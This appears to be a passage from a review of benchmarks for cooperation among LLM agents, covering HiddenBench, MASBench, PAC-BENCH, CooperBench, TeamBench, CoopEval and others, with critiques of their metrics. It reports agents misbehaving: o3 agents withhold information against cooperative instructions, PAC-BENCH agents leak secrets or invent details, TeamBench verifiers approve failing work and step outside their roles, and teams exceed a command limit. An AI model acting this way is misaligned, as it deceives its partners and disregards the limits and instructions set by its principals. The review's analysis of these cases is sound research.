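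That explanation fits GPT-4.1 well but Gemini-2.5-Flash less well. A secretary can repeat only what agents have already said, yet it raised Gemini's accuracy by 54 points. Either the agents had stated many of the decisive facts and then overlooked them, or the summaries showed them that something was missing. Checking which private facts appeared in each transcript would distinguish these possibilities.

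The protocol's gains are probably larger on these 18 tasks than they would be on the full benchmark. In free discussion across all 65 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored about 34% and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0%. The baselines on the 18 tasks were 3.7% and 17.3%, which is surprisingly low given that 15 of the tasks were a random sample, and the paper doesn't explain why. The final scores of 73% to 80% are more informative than the size of the improvement.

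The protocol also suits these tasks unusually well. In a hidden profile, the initially leading option is always wrong, and the private facts are mostly evidence against it. Asking each agent for a reason to doubt that option therefore prompts the agent to mention its private fact. The same instruction might lead a team away from the right answer on tasks where the first impression is correct. HiddenBench can't measure that risk because it contains no such tasks.

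One experiment shows that dissent can lower a team's accuracy even on hidden profiles. On the three hand-written tasks, instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to be adversarial raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash teams were already finding the answer 88.9% of the time, and the same change lowered their accuracy to 30.6%.

### Crediting the model or the scaffold

If a protocol can raise a score this much, the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and what form its messages take. *MASBench* varies the scaffold systematically in three types of shared-goal task, using mostly small or inexpensive models from 2025.

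The clearest results come from 200 scheduling problems. Five agents have to find a 20-minute meeting slot within five days, and each sees only its own calendar. Between two and five slots suit everybody. In the basic setup, the agents discuss times freely for a few rounds. The researchers then add three kinds of help, one after another:

- A record of the negotiation, including which slots the agents have proposed and rejected.
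- A list of each agent's free time, so that it doesn't have to work this out from its appointments.
- A protocol with three phases. Agents name the half-days when they have the most free time, propose specific slots within the most popular ones, and vote yes or no on a numbered list. A slot wins only if all five vote yes.

| Model | Free discussion | With a record | With a record and free times | With all three |
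| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 27% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 39.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate almost tripled without any change to the model. Most of the improvement from memory came from keeping a record of the negotiation, and the list of free times added only 1.5 points. The protocol added another 25 points. The researchers didn't test the protocol without the memory, so its separate effect is unknown.

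*MASBench* describes the underlying model's capability as decisive, noting that Qwen-Plus had the highest score in all three types of task. In scheduling, however, Qwen-Plus led only narrowly with the full scaffold, scheduling 127 of the 200 meetings, compared with 126 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 125 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In free discussion, it was behind both. GPT-5-nano was last in every setup, so the model matters, but the order of the other three depends on the scaffold.

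The researchers also tried two general-purpose frameworks for running teams of agents, CAMEL and AgentVerse, on a sample of 60 scheduling problems. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite succeeded 6.7% of the time with CAMEL, 13.3% with AgentVerse, and 66.7% with the full scaffold from the table. Any one of these figures alone could mislead a reader about how well the model schedules meetings with others. A fair comparison would test every model with the same scaffolds, report results for more than one scaffold, and treat each score as a result of the model and scaffold together.

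One scheduling problem shows that a failure may have little to do with cooperation. All five agents were free on day 4 from 08:00 to 08:20. In free discussion, they kept proposing other times and never agreed. With memory, four of them voted yes to the right slot, and the fifth replied with only "Day 4 08:00-08:20." The agent that coordinated the discussion didn't count this as a yes, and the run ended without a meeting. With the protocol, all five voted for the slot in the third round.

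The protocol also fixes many of the choices that a cooperative agent would otherwise have to make, such as when to share availability, how much to reveal and when to stop proposing new times. An agent therefore mainly has to read its calendar correctly and answer in the right format. A 63% success rate is encouraging for anyone who wants meetings scheduled, but it may be weaker evidence of the agents' own initiative than a lower score in free discussion.

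In another task from *MASBench*, four to eight agents carry wood, sand and stone to warehouses on a grid, and each sees only the squares around it. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 18.6 out of 100 when its agents had neither memory nor messages, 50.1 with memory alone, and 60.1 when agents could also send structured messages to teammates they chose. Agents with memory but no messages therefore reached 83% of the score achieved with both. The choice of recipient also mattered, since Qwen-Plus agents that sent free-form messages to random teammates did no better than agents without messages.

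The remaining task divides the evidence for a question between two agents. Unlike in HiddenBench, the agents are told that their information is incomplete and that they must use their partner's. Even so, an agent can act as if its own evidence were complete. In one example, the question was which of two fictional authors had won more awards. One agent, Alice, could see three awards for the first author and none for the second, while its partner had a record of four awards for the second. Alice answered before its partner had spoken. Under a protocol with separate tags for questions, replies and answers, Alice first asked about the missing awards and then answered correctly.

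Across all 300 questions, the protocol raised scores by between 1 and 7 points out of 100 and shortened conversations by at least 45%. DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 54.4 to 55.2. These numbers are hard to interpret because *MASBench* doesn't report how each model does when one agent has all the evidence. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the official one, so short or badly formatted answers also lose points. In a sample of 40 failures, 16 were incomplete answers and 11 broke the format rules.

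### When sharing everything is a failure

Agents nearly solved HiddenBench when their information was disclosed automatically, but many real agents have information that they shouldn't pass on. The scheduling prompts in *MASBench* include an instruction not to reveal full calendars, but agents that reveal them lose no points.

Each of the 100 scenarios in *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has two agents with a shared goal, separate private memories and rules about what each may not disclose. For example, a logistics company's agent might have to help choose an online retailer to work with without revealing the company's existing contract with another retailer. The agents succeed jointly only if they meet every requirement of the task and neither breaks its privacy rules.

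The agents used four models from 2024 and 2025. The table averages the results over all four possible partners for each model that starts the conversation.

| Model that starts | Task completed, no privacy rules | Task completed, with rules | Rules kept | Task completed and rules kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
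| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy constraints substantially degrade collaboration, though their evidence is mixed. The average share of task requirements that pairs met fell for all four models, but only by 3 to 8 points. The share of tasks completed in full fell for two models and rose for the other two.

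The joint scores help explain how Qwen-3-32B could complete more tasks under the rules and still come last. When it started the conversation, pairs kept the rules in 69.5% of all scenarios, but in only 40% of those where they completed the task, compared with about 95% of those where they failed. These pairs therefore leaked more often when they completed the task, perhaps because they completed it by disclosing protected facts. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, there was no such trade-off, since pairs kept the rules 76% of the time when they completed the task and 69% when they didn't.

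Qwen-3-32B scored higher than Claude-4.5-Sonnet on task completion here (46.3% to 41.3%), but lower on the joint score. Neither score is a pure measure of cooperation, because an agent may fail the task by protecting its owner's secrets.

Park and colleagues found three recurring problems in the transcripts. About 75% of the most serious privacy violations happened within an agent's first three messages. In about 35% of sampled cases, agents kept their secrets by being so vague that their partners couldn't act on what they said. Park and colleagues attribute 41% of the sampled task failures to agents that made up a detail when they couldn't disclose the real one, instead of saying that they couldn't answer. An invented detail is worse for a partner than silence, because the partner will probably use it.

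The choice of starting model affected joint success about twice as much as the choice of partner. But having one strong member may matter more than who goes first, since every pair that included GPT-5.1 had a joint score of at least 30%, and no pair without it scored above 26%. When the researchers instructed the second agent to structure the discussion instead, joint scores changed by between −7.5 and +5 points.

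The highest achievable score is uncertain. A language model checked whether each goal was achievable under its rules, and people also validated the 100 scenarios, but there is no reference solution that completes every task without a leak. Language models also judged task completion and helped judge the leaks. Some of the 46% of scenarios that GPT-5.1's pairs failed may therefore be impossible, or may be successes that the judge missed.

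### Unequal channels

In the experiments so far, teammates who want to share a fact can write it down. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) makes this harder by giving agents different means of communication. It also reports results for models from 2026 on its bomb-defusal game.

In one experiment, three agents have to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire. The first can see the bomb and speak, but can't hear. The second has the manual and can hear, but can communicate only with 42 hand emoji. The third holds the cutters and can hear and speak, but can't see. In a simple puzzle, the first agent describes the bomb aloud, the second looks up the wire and signals its number, and the first relays the number to the third. The agents have to agree on what the emoji mean while they play.

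Across 1,512 games with seven models, teams succeeded 49% of the time. Success rates ranged from 20.4% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Part of this range comes from differences in settings, because Li and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning for three of the models, including Qwen, to save money. When they let Qwen reason without a limit, its success rate rose to 59.7%.

A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with the view of the bomb, the manual and the cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 41% for a team of three. So dividing a task can still lower the success rate of a model from 2026. The experiment can't separate the effect of dividing the facts from the effect of restricting the channels, because no version divides the facts among agents that can all write freely.

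The gap between a single agent and the team varied by type of puzzle. When the light on the bomb changed colour every round, a single agent solved every standard puzzle, while the team solved 28%. By the time an instruction had passed through all three agents, it was often out of date. In puzzles that required remembering a sequence of flashes, the single agent and the team each solved only 44% of the standard versions, because the start of the sequence had dropped out of the chat history. Without the single-agent test, an evaluator might have mistaken this memory limit for poor cooperation.

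The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Luna's teams three levels of hints, from general principles about who can receive what to a procedure that named each role, but none improved success over no hints. The protocols in HiddenBench and *MASBench* also included instructions on how to communicate, but they divided the conversation into stages and specified what agents should contribute at each one. This structure may matter more than an accurate description of the problem, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

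### Hidden need for a partner

An agent may also not know that it needs help. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, built the HiddenCoop benchmark around this problem. Two agents tidy a simulated home, where some kinds of object take both agents to lift. An agent discovers which kinds only by trying to pick objects up, and its partner learns the result only if it was involved or receives a message.

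HiddenCoop pairs each cooperative episode with an ordinary version that has the same rooms, starting positions and goals, but in which one agent can carry everything. There are 74 pairs across two simulators. The agents don't know which version they are in, so always calling for help would waste time in the ordinary one. This makes HiddenCoop a useful complement to HiddenBench, where distrusting the obvious answer always helps.

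Cai and colleagues report that their own planning method completed 99.3% of the cooperative tasks in one simulator and 58.3% in the other. The method uses a language model to estimate how many useful objects remain and where they might be, and a search algorithm to work out what both agents should do. The scores therefore reflect the search algorithm at least as much as the language model. A lower score in a cooperative episode than in its twin wouldn't necessarily show poor communication, since two agents that have to carry an object together can't do other work in the meantime.

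## Experiments that separate unwillingness from inability

A team of LLM agents can score badly because its members won't help each other, because they can't do the work, or because they try to help and get it wrong. More scores of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have automated part of the agents' job, given the same work to a single agent, and prevented agents from doing each other's jobs.

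### An office where sharing is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulated company in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales data. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces drawn at random, so it has to get most of them from other agents. A public directory lists who holds each piece. In its turn, an agent can make any number of requests, send any number of pieces and submit any tasks that are ready. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

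The prompt tells each agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. The game credits $10,000 to the agent that submits a completed task, and nothing to an agent for sending a piece. An agent that follows the instruction should answer every request, but one that maximises only its own revenue gains and loses nothing directly by answering. Yadav and colleagues call this deliberate divergence between the instruction and the individual payoff the instruction-utility gap. The agents therefore share a goal only if they adopt the one in the instruction.

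For comparison, the researchers wrote a script that asks every listed holder for each missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as possible. Collecting the pieces takes one round and submitting the task takes another, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The script averaged 204 completed tasks.

Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the performance ceiling, but a team could do better because agents can send pieces that nobody has asked for. If all ten agents sent everything to everyone in the first round, each could then submit two tasks in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 380. The percentages below therefore compare the agents with a sensible routine, not with the best possible play.

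### Automating half of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, with five runs per condition. In one version of the game, the system requested every missing piece each round, so the agents only had to reply and submit their tasks. In another, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the script's 204.

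| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

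Gemini-2.5-Flash agents were mostly willing to share information but bad at asking for it. Their baseline score looks like poor cooperation, though the team did well when the system made the requests and badly when the system only answered them. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern, with automatic requests making almost no difference and automatic replies raising its score from 16.9% to 94.9%.

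Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understand the game and choose to withhold information. Their paper also reports that general capability doesn't predict performance, since o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini. The correlation between a model's rating on a public leaderboard and its output was 0.16. With only eight models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

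The conclusion about withholding doesn't fully follow, because automatic replies remove the work of sharing as well as the choice to share. To answer a request, an agent has to find it in a long prompt, copy the exact name of the piece and add its value, while also keeping track of its own two tasks. A score of 94.9% shows that o3 can ask and submit, but not that it can do both while also answering nine colleagues.

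### Withholding or overload

The result for o3-mini is the hardest to explain by unwillingness. At baseline, its agents answered 94.6% of requests, but with automatic requests the team's output fell from about 103 tasks to 35. If the agents had kept answering at that rate, output should have stayed the same or risen.

The appendix reports how often agents answered requests and how often they submitted tasks for which they had all the pieces. (An answer rate above 100% means that agents also sent pieces without being asked.)

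| Model | Requests answered: baseline | Requests answered: requests automated | Ready tasks submitted: baseline | Ready tasks submitted: requests automated | Ready tasks submitted: replies automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% | 99.8% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108.1% | 95.9% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

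When requests were sent automatically, o3-mini's agents still answered about three quarters of them. If they had missed requests at random and the system had repeated each missed request in the next round, an average task would have taken about 2.9 rounds instead of 2, and the team would still have reached roughly two thirds of the script's score. It reached 17%, so the agents must have missed the same requests repeatedly or failed at something else as well.

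The o3-mini agents submitted only 60.7% of their ready tasks, down from 95.4%. An agent that hoards information to get ahead would still submit its own finished work, since this benefits the agent as well as the company. GPT-5-mini's agents also submitted a smaller share of their ready tasks, and they completed half as many tasks as before even though they answered a larger share of requests. This looks more like agents losing track of their work than refusing to help.

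But some of these numbers are unreliable. Another appendix table gives o3-mini's baseline answer rate as 70.5%, apparently for the same runs. If that is correct, automatic requests didn't make its agents any less responsive. The share of ready tasks submitted also can't be a simple count. A task stays on an agent's list until the agent submits it, so at most 20 tasks can be left at the end. Since o3 submitted 34 on average, its share would be at least 63%, not 44.6%. The measure may count a waiting task again in every round, in which case it partly reflects delay.

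The evidence that the agents had too much to read is mixed. Multiplying messages per task by completed tasks gives roughly 450 messages per run for o3-mini at baseline and 820 with automatic requests. That is nearly twice as many, but still only about four per agent per round. In a separate test with 20 agents instead of ten, o3-mini's output per agent fell by only 9%, although DeepSeek-R1's fell by half. (The paper reports a collapse in the share of ready tasks submitted in the larger teams. But the figures for 20 agents are simply completed tasks divided by 400, so they aren't comparable with those for ten.)

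The automatic requests may also have changed the conversation. In a sample prompt from the appendix, agents offer each other swaps, such as a quarter's sales data for a department's budget. An agent that shares because it expects something in return may stop sharing when a request comes without an offer. That would be a failure to cooperate that depends on how other agents ask, and the baseline answer rate wouldn't reveal it.

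Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the agents' "private thoughts", the explanations that the prompt required them to write each turn. Phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini agents hardly ever mentioned withholding even though their teams did poorly, averaging only 27 tasks per run. A phrase search can miss intentions that an agent doesn't write down, but these results don't support the idea that o3-mini was withholding deliberately.

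For o3, deliberate withholding is much more plausible. Its agents described pieces of information as bargaining chips and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. The paper calls this language spontaneous and says the environment has no financial framing. But the prompt lists each agent's revenue in dollars, marks which entry belongs to the agent reading it, and includes a warning that agents can alter the values they send. Some agents may have taken the revenue list as their real objective, in which case they misunderstood the goal more than they refused to pursue it. Because all ten agents were copies of the same model and shared a message channel, one agent's talk of trading could also easily spread to the others.

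A better test would put one LLM agent among nine scripted ones and vary how many requests it receives. An overloaded agent should answer reliably when it gets only one request, while an unwilling agent would still refuse.

### Instructions, bonuses and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues then tried three separate changes to the original game. The first told agents exactly what to do (request everything you need, send what others request, submit as soon as you can). The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece shared. The third hid other agents' revenues, public system messages, and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

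| Model | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Revenues hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

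The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. This is consistent with an agent that can share but doesn't without an incentive. Even with the bonus, the team scored half as much as the script.

Yadav and colleagues classify GPT-5-mini as capable but uncooperative, yet it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. If the instructions fixed only inability and the bonus fixed only unwillingness, the bonus should have helped it more. But the instructions also tell agents to send what others request, so they address willingness as well as skill. The bonus also reminds agents that sharing matters, so comparing it with an unpaid reminder of the same length would help isolate the effect of the incentive.

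Hiding revenues seems to have helped several models, perhaps because the revenue list had made them competitive. But this condition removed three things at once, so the list may not be responsible. GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 113.6% is less impressive than it looks, since it only went from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 15% is within the variation between runs.

### Two programmers against one

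*CooperBench* instead compares two agents with one agent working alone. Each of its 652 coding tasks consists of two features to add to the same software. In the pair condition, each agent gets one feature, sees only that feature's description and works on a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time. The evaluators then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implements both features, so the total work is the same.

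In CooperBench's first results, from January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. The project's May 2026 report gives pairs a success rate of 51%. The model, the software around it and the way the agents exchanged work had all changed, so the increase does not show that agents' ability to cooperate had doubled.

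| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | GPT-5.5 |
| Scaffold | OpenHands | Mainly Codex |
| How pairs exchange work | Messages between isolated copies | A shared git repository |
| Success of pairs | About 25% for the two leading models | 51% |
| Success of one agent | Roughly twice the pairs' rate | 56% |

A shared Git repository lets agents fetch each other's code instead of relying on descriptions of it. The scaffold may matter too. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 working alone did about equally well with Codex (54%) and a second scaffold (56%), but pairs succeeded 50% of the time with Codex and 42% with the other. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference.

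Comparing pairs with a single agent from the same study is safer because both use the same model. By this measure, the pairs' disadvantage shrank from about a half to less than a tenth. The remaining gap of about 5 points could be chance. If the tasks were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time with no real difference, but many tasks reuse the same features, so they aren't fully independent.

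A more structured team did better than either, succeeding 61% of the time. One agent led and the other assisted, and they shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. On a sample of 50 tasks, the team succeeded 62% of the time with all its tools, 42% without the task list, and 33% without the scratchpad. Removing the written protocol for working together did no harm, as teams without it succeeded 62% of the time on the full benchmark.

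The report also shows why pairs failed. In 32% of all pairs, both agents submitted identical code, because each had fetched the other's changes and one feature had been lost. In 72% of failures, no tests ran, usually because the combined code couldn't be applied or loaded. Agents that copy each other's work too readily are failing to combine the parts, not withholding anything. The January results also suggest this, since messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate.

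The structured team mostly solved this by making one agent responsible for the finished product. The lead typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its assistant stopped, combining the code and rerunning the tests. Adding the two agents' median times gives about 6.6 minutes of work, compared with 3.8 for the solo agent. The team therefore had more agent time to do the same amount of assigned work. To show that the second agent was worth having, the researchers could give a solo agent the same extra time and tell it to check its work.

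### Keeping agents in their roles

A team can also get a good score because one member does all the work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with file permissions. A planner can read the full requirements but can't edit the code. An executor edits the code but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. The benchmark has 851 task templates, mostly adapted from real bug reports.

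Besides the team and a solo agent with full access, Kim and colleagues test a restricted agent, which has the executor's tools and brief but no colleagues. This shows how much the missing requirements matter. They then calculate how much of the loss the team recovers:

TNI = (team − restricted) / max(0.05, solo − restricted),

where TNI stands for the Teamwork Necessity Index and each term is a score between 0 and 1. If the solo agent scores 0.8, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.6, the team has recovered half of the loss. If the restricted agent does as well as the solo agent, the task can't show whether anyone passed on the requirements. CooperBench's solo baseline alone can't identify such tasks.

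In a comparison of 400 runs, enforcing the roles changed who did the work but made no significant difference to the pass rate, so pass rates alone would not have revealed the change. When only the prompt assigned roles, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement.

The message logs help locate failures. In 792 runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The executor may have followed some requirements without repeating the words, so the 24% is a minimum. Still, most of the loss seems to happen after the planner has shared what it knows. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49% of the time. In a test with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

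On a 90-task subset, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.6% of tasks alone and 37.8% as a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from teamwork, while Gemma 4 31B lost 5.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it already does well. Across 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, teams scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent on the fifth of tasks where it scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on the three fifths where it scored highest.

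Sorting the tasks this way exaggerates the pattern. Some tasks end up in the lowest group because the solo agent had an unlucky run, and almost any second attempt at them would do better. The reverse happens in the highest group. Using one set of solo runs to sort the tasks and another to measure the team's gain would remove this effect.

The scoring rules matter too. Kim and colleagues count a run as a pass if its only fault is in the final sign-off file, because that file shows whether the team followed procedure, not the quality of its work. Otherwise, a run in which the team fixed the software but filled in the file incorrectly would look like a failed collaboration.

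Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, used a TeamBench task that allows the whole team 20 commands. Teams exceeded the limit in all five trials without a running total, and in four out of five when they could see one. When the software refused every command after the twentieth, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task didn't fall. According to Heng, each agent had good reasons for its own commands, but no agent was responsible for the total. Five trials per version is very few, but exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily mean that any agent was unwilling to cooperate.

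*ALEM*, a survival game, scores ordinary progress separately from achievements that need several agents. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on it in teams of identical agents. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available ordinary reward and 4.2% of the coordination reward, while Gemini-3.1-Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%. Models that make similar ordinary progress can therefore differ widely in coordination, but we can't tell from a low coordination score whether the agents were unwilling to join in or failed to arrive on time.

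### Does the group do more than its members?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for coordination in the agents' behaviour instead of their score. Ten agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so some have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

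The test uses the idea of synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random and succeed only if their choices differ. Either choice alone says nothing about whether they succeeded, but the two together settle it. Riedl's main measure is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess measured against an equal share of the target, and I, as in the audit of team games, measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of what the individual guesses predict. Ten agents that behave alike push the value down, because the sum counts the same information ten times.

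Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a fictional personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The corrected measure was above zero on average under all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore comes from combining the groups, and the test can't reliably identify a coordinated team from a single game.

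Telling agents to think about the others made the groups more stable and their members' roles more distinct, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Neither synergy nor similarity between the agents predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. This makes sense for the guessing game, where the agents need to pursue the same total without all making the same correction.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents this measure as a way to test whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. It does so in a statistical sense, but the phrase usually suggests that a team achieves more than one agent could, and Riedl states explicitly that the study doesn't test that. In preliminary experiments with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and a single agent with the same feedback could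 find the number by repeatedly halving the range. The measure also provides little evidence about willingness, because the agents in this game can't send messages and have nothing to withhold.

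## Experiments with conflicting goals

In the office simulation and the coding tasks, researchers instructed the agents to work for a common result, so an agent that refused to help disobeyed its instructions. When agents have private objectives, one that refuses may be doing what it was told. To judge its choices fairly, evaluators must work out what a self-interested player would do, which is easiest when everyone can see all the payoffs.

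### Four dilemmas with open payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on four social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The prompt lists every player's payoffs, and the players choose simultaneously without talking.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute 1 point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
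- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest 4 more points with a partner, who quadruples whatever it receives. The partner decides whether to share the proceeds without knowing how much it will get.

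In the first two games, defecting earns a player more whatever the others do. The other two games take several steps of reasoning. A seller who expects the other to name a price of 5 earns 6 by naming 4, but if both sellers think of this, naming 3 is better than naming 4, and so on down to 2. In the trust game, the partner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who realises this won't invest.

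The six agents used models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o. Each model played every other model and itself.

| Game | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Average payoff | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 10% |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 3% |
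| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 6% |
| Trust | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 9% |

The five newer models defected nearly all the time, including the two that didn't use reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma confirm this. Each player starts with 1 point, loses 1 if it cooperates, and gains 2 if the other player cooperates. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so an average of 1.10 means the agents cooperated about 10% of the time. GPT-4o alone would account for about 8 of those 10 percentage points.

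However, GPT-4o may have cooperated by chance rather than out of goodwill. The agents could answer with probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o identified the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". An agent that flips a coin in a prisoner's dilemma has a cooperation rate of 50%, but it also gets exploited. GPT-4o earned 0.72 points on average, less than if everybody had defected.

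### Changing the incentives

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. The simplest is repetition. Two players meet again after each round with probability 0.8, so they play five rounds on average, and each sees what happened in the last three. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. The other player earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points by always cooperating. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average.

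With the reputation mechanism, players get a new partner every round but can see how that partner behaved towards others. One version shows only the partner's own past games, while another also shows the past games of that partner's previous opponents.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and is better when the other player delegates too.

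A contract changes the payoffs. For example, two players in the prisoner's dilemma might agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

| First player | Second player | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
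| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the contract, a player earns 1 more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and the contract reverses this. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Each payment only moves points from one player to the other and creates no new ones.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, they voted, and the winning proposal became available to everyone. A contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. The table gives the average share of the possible gain across the four games.

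| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

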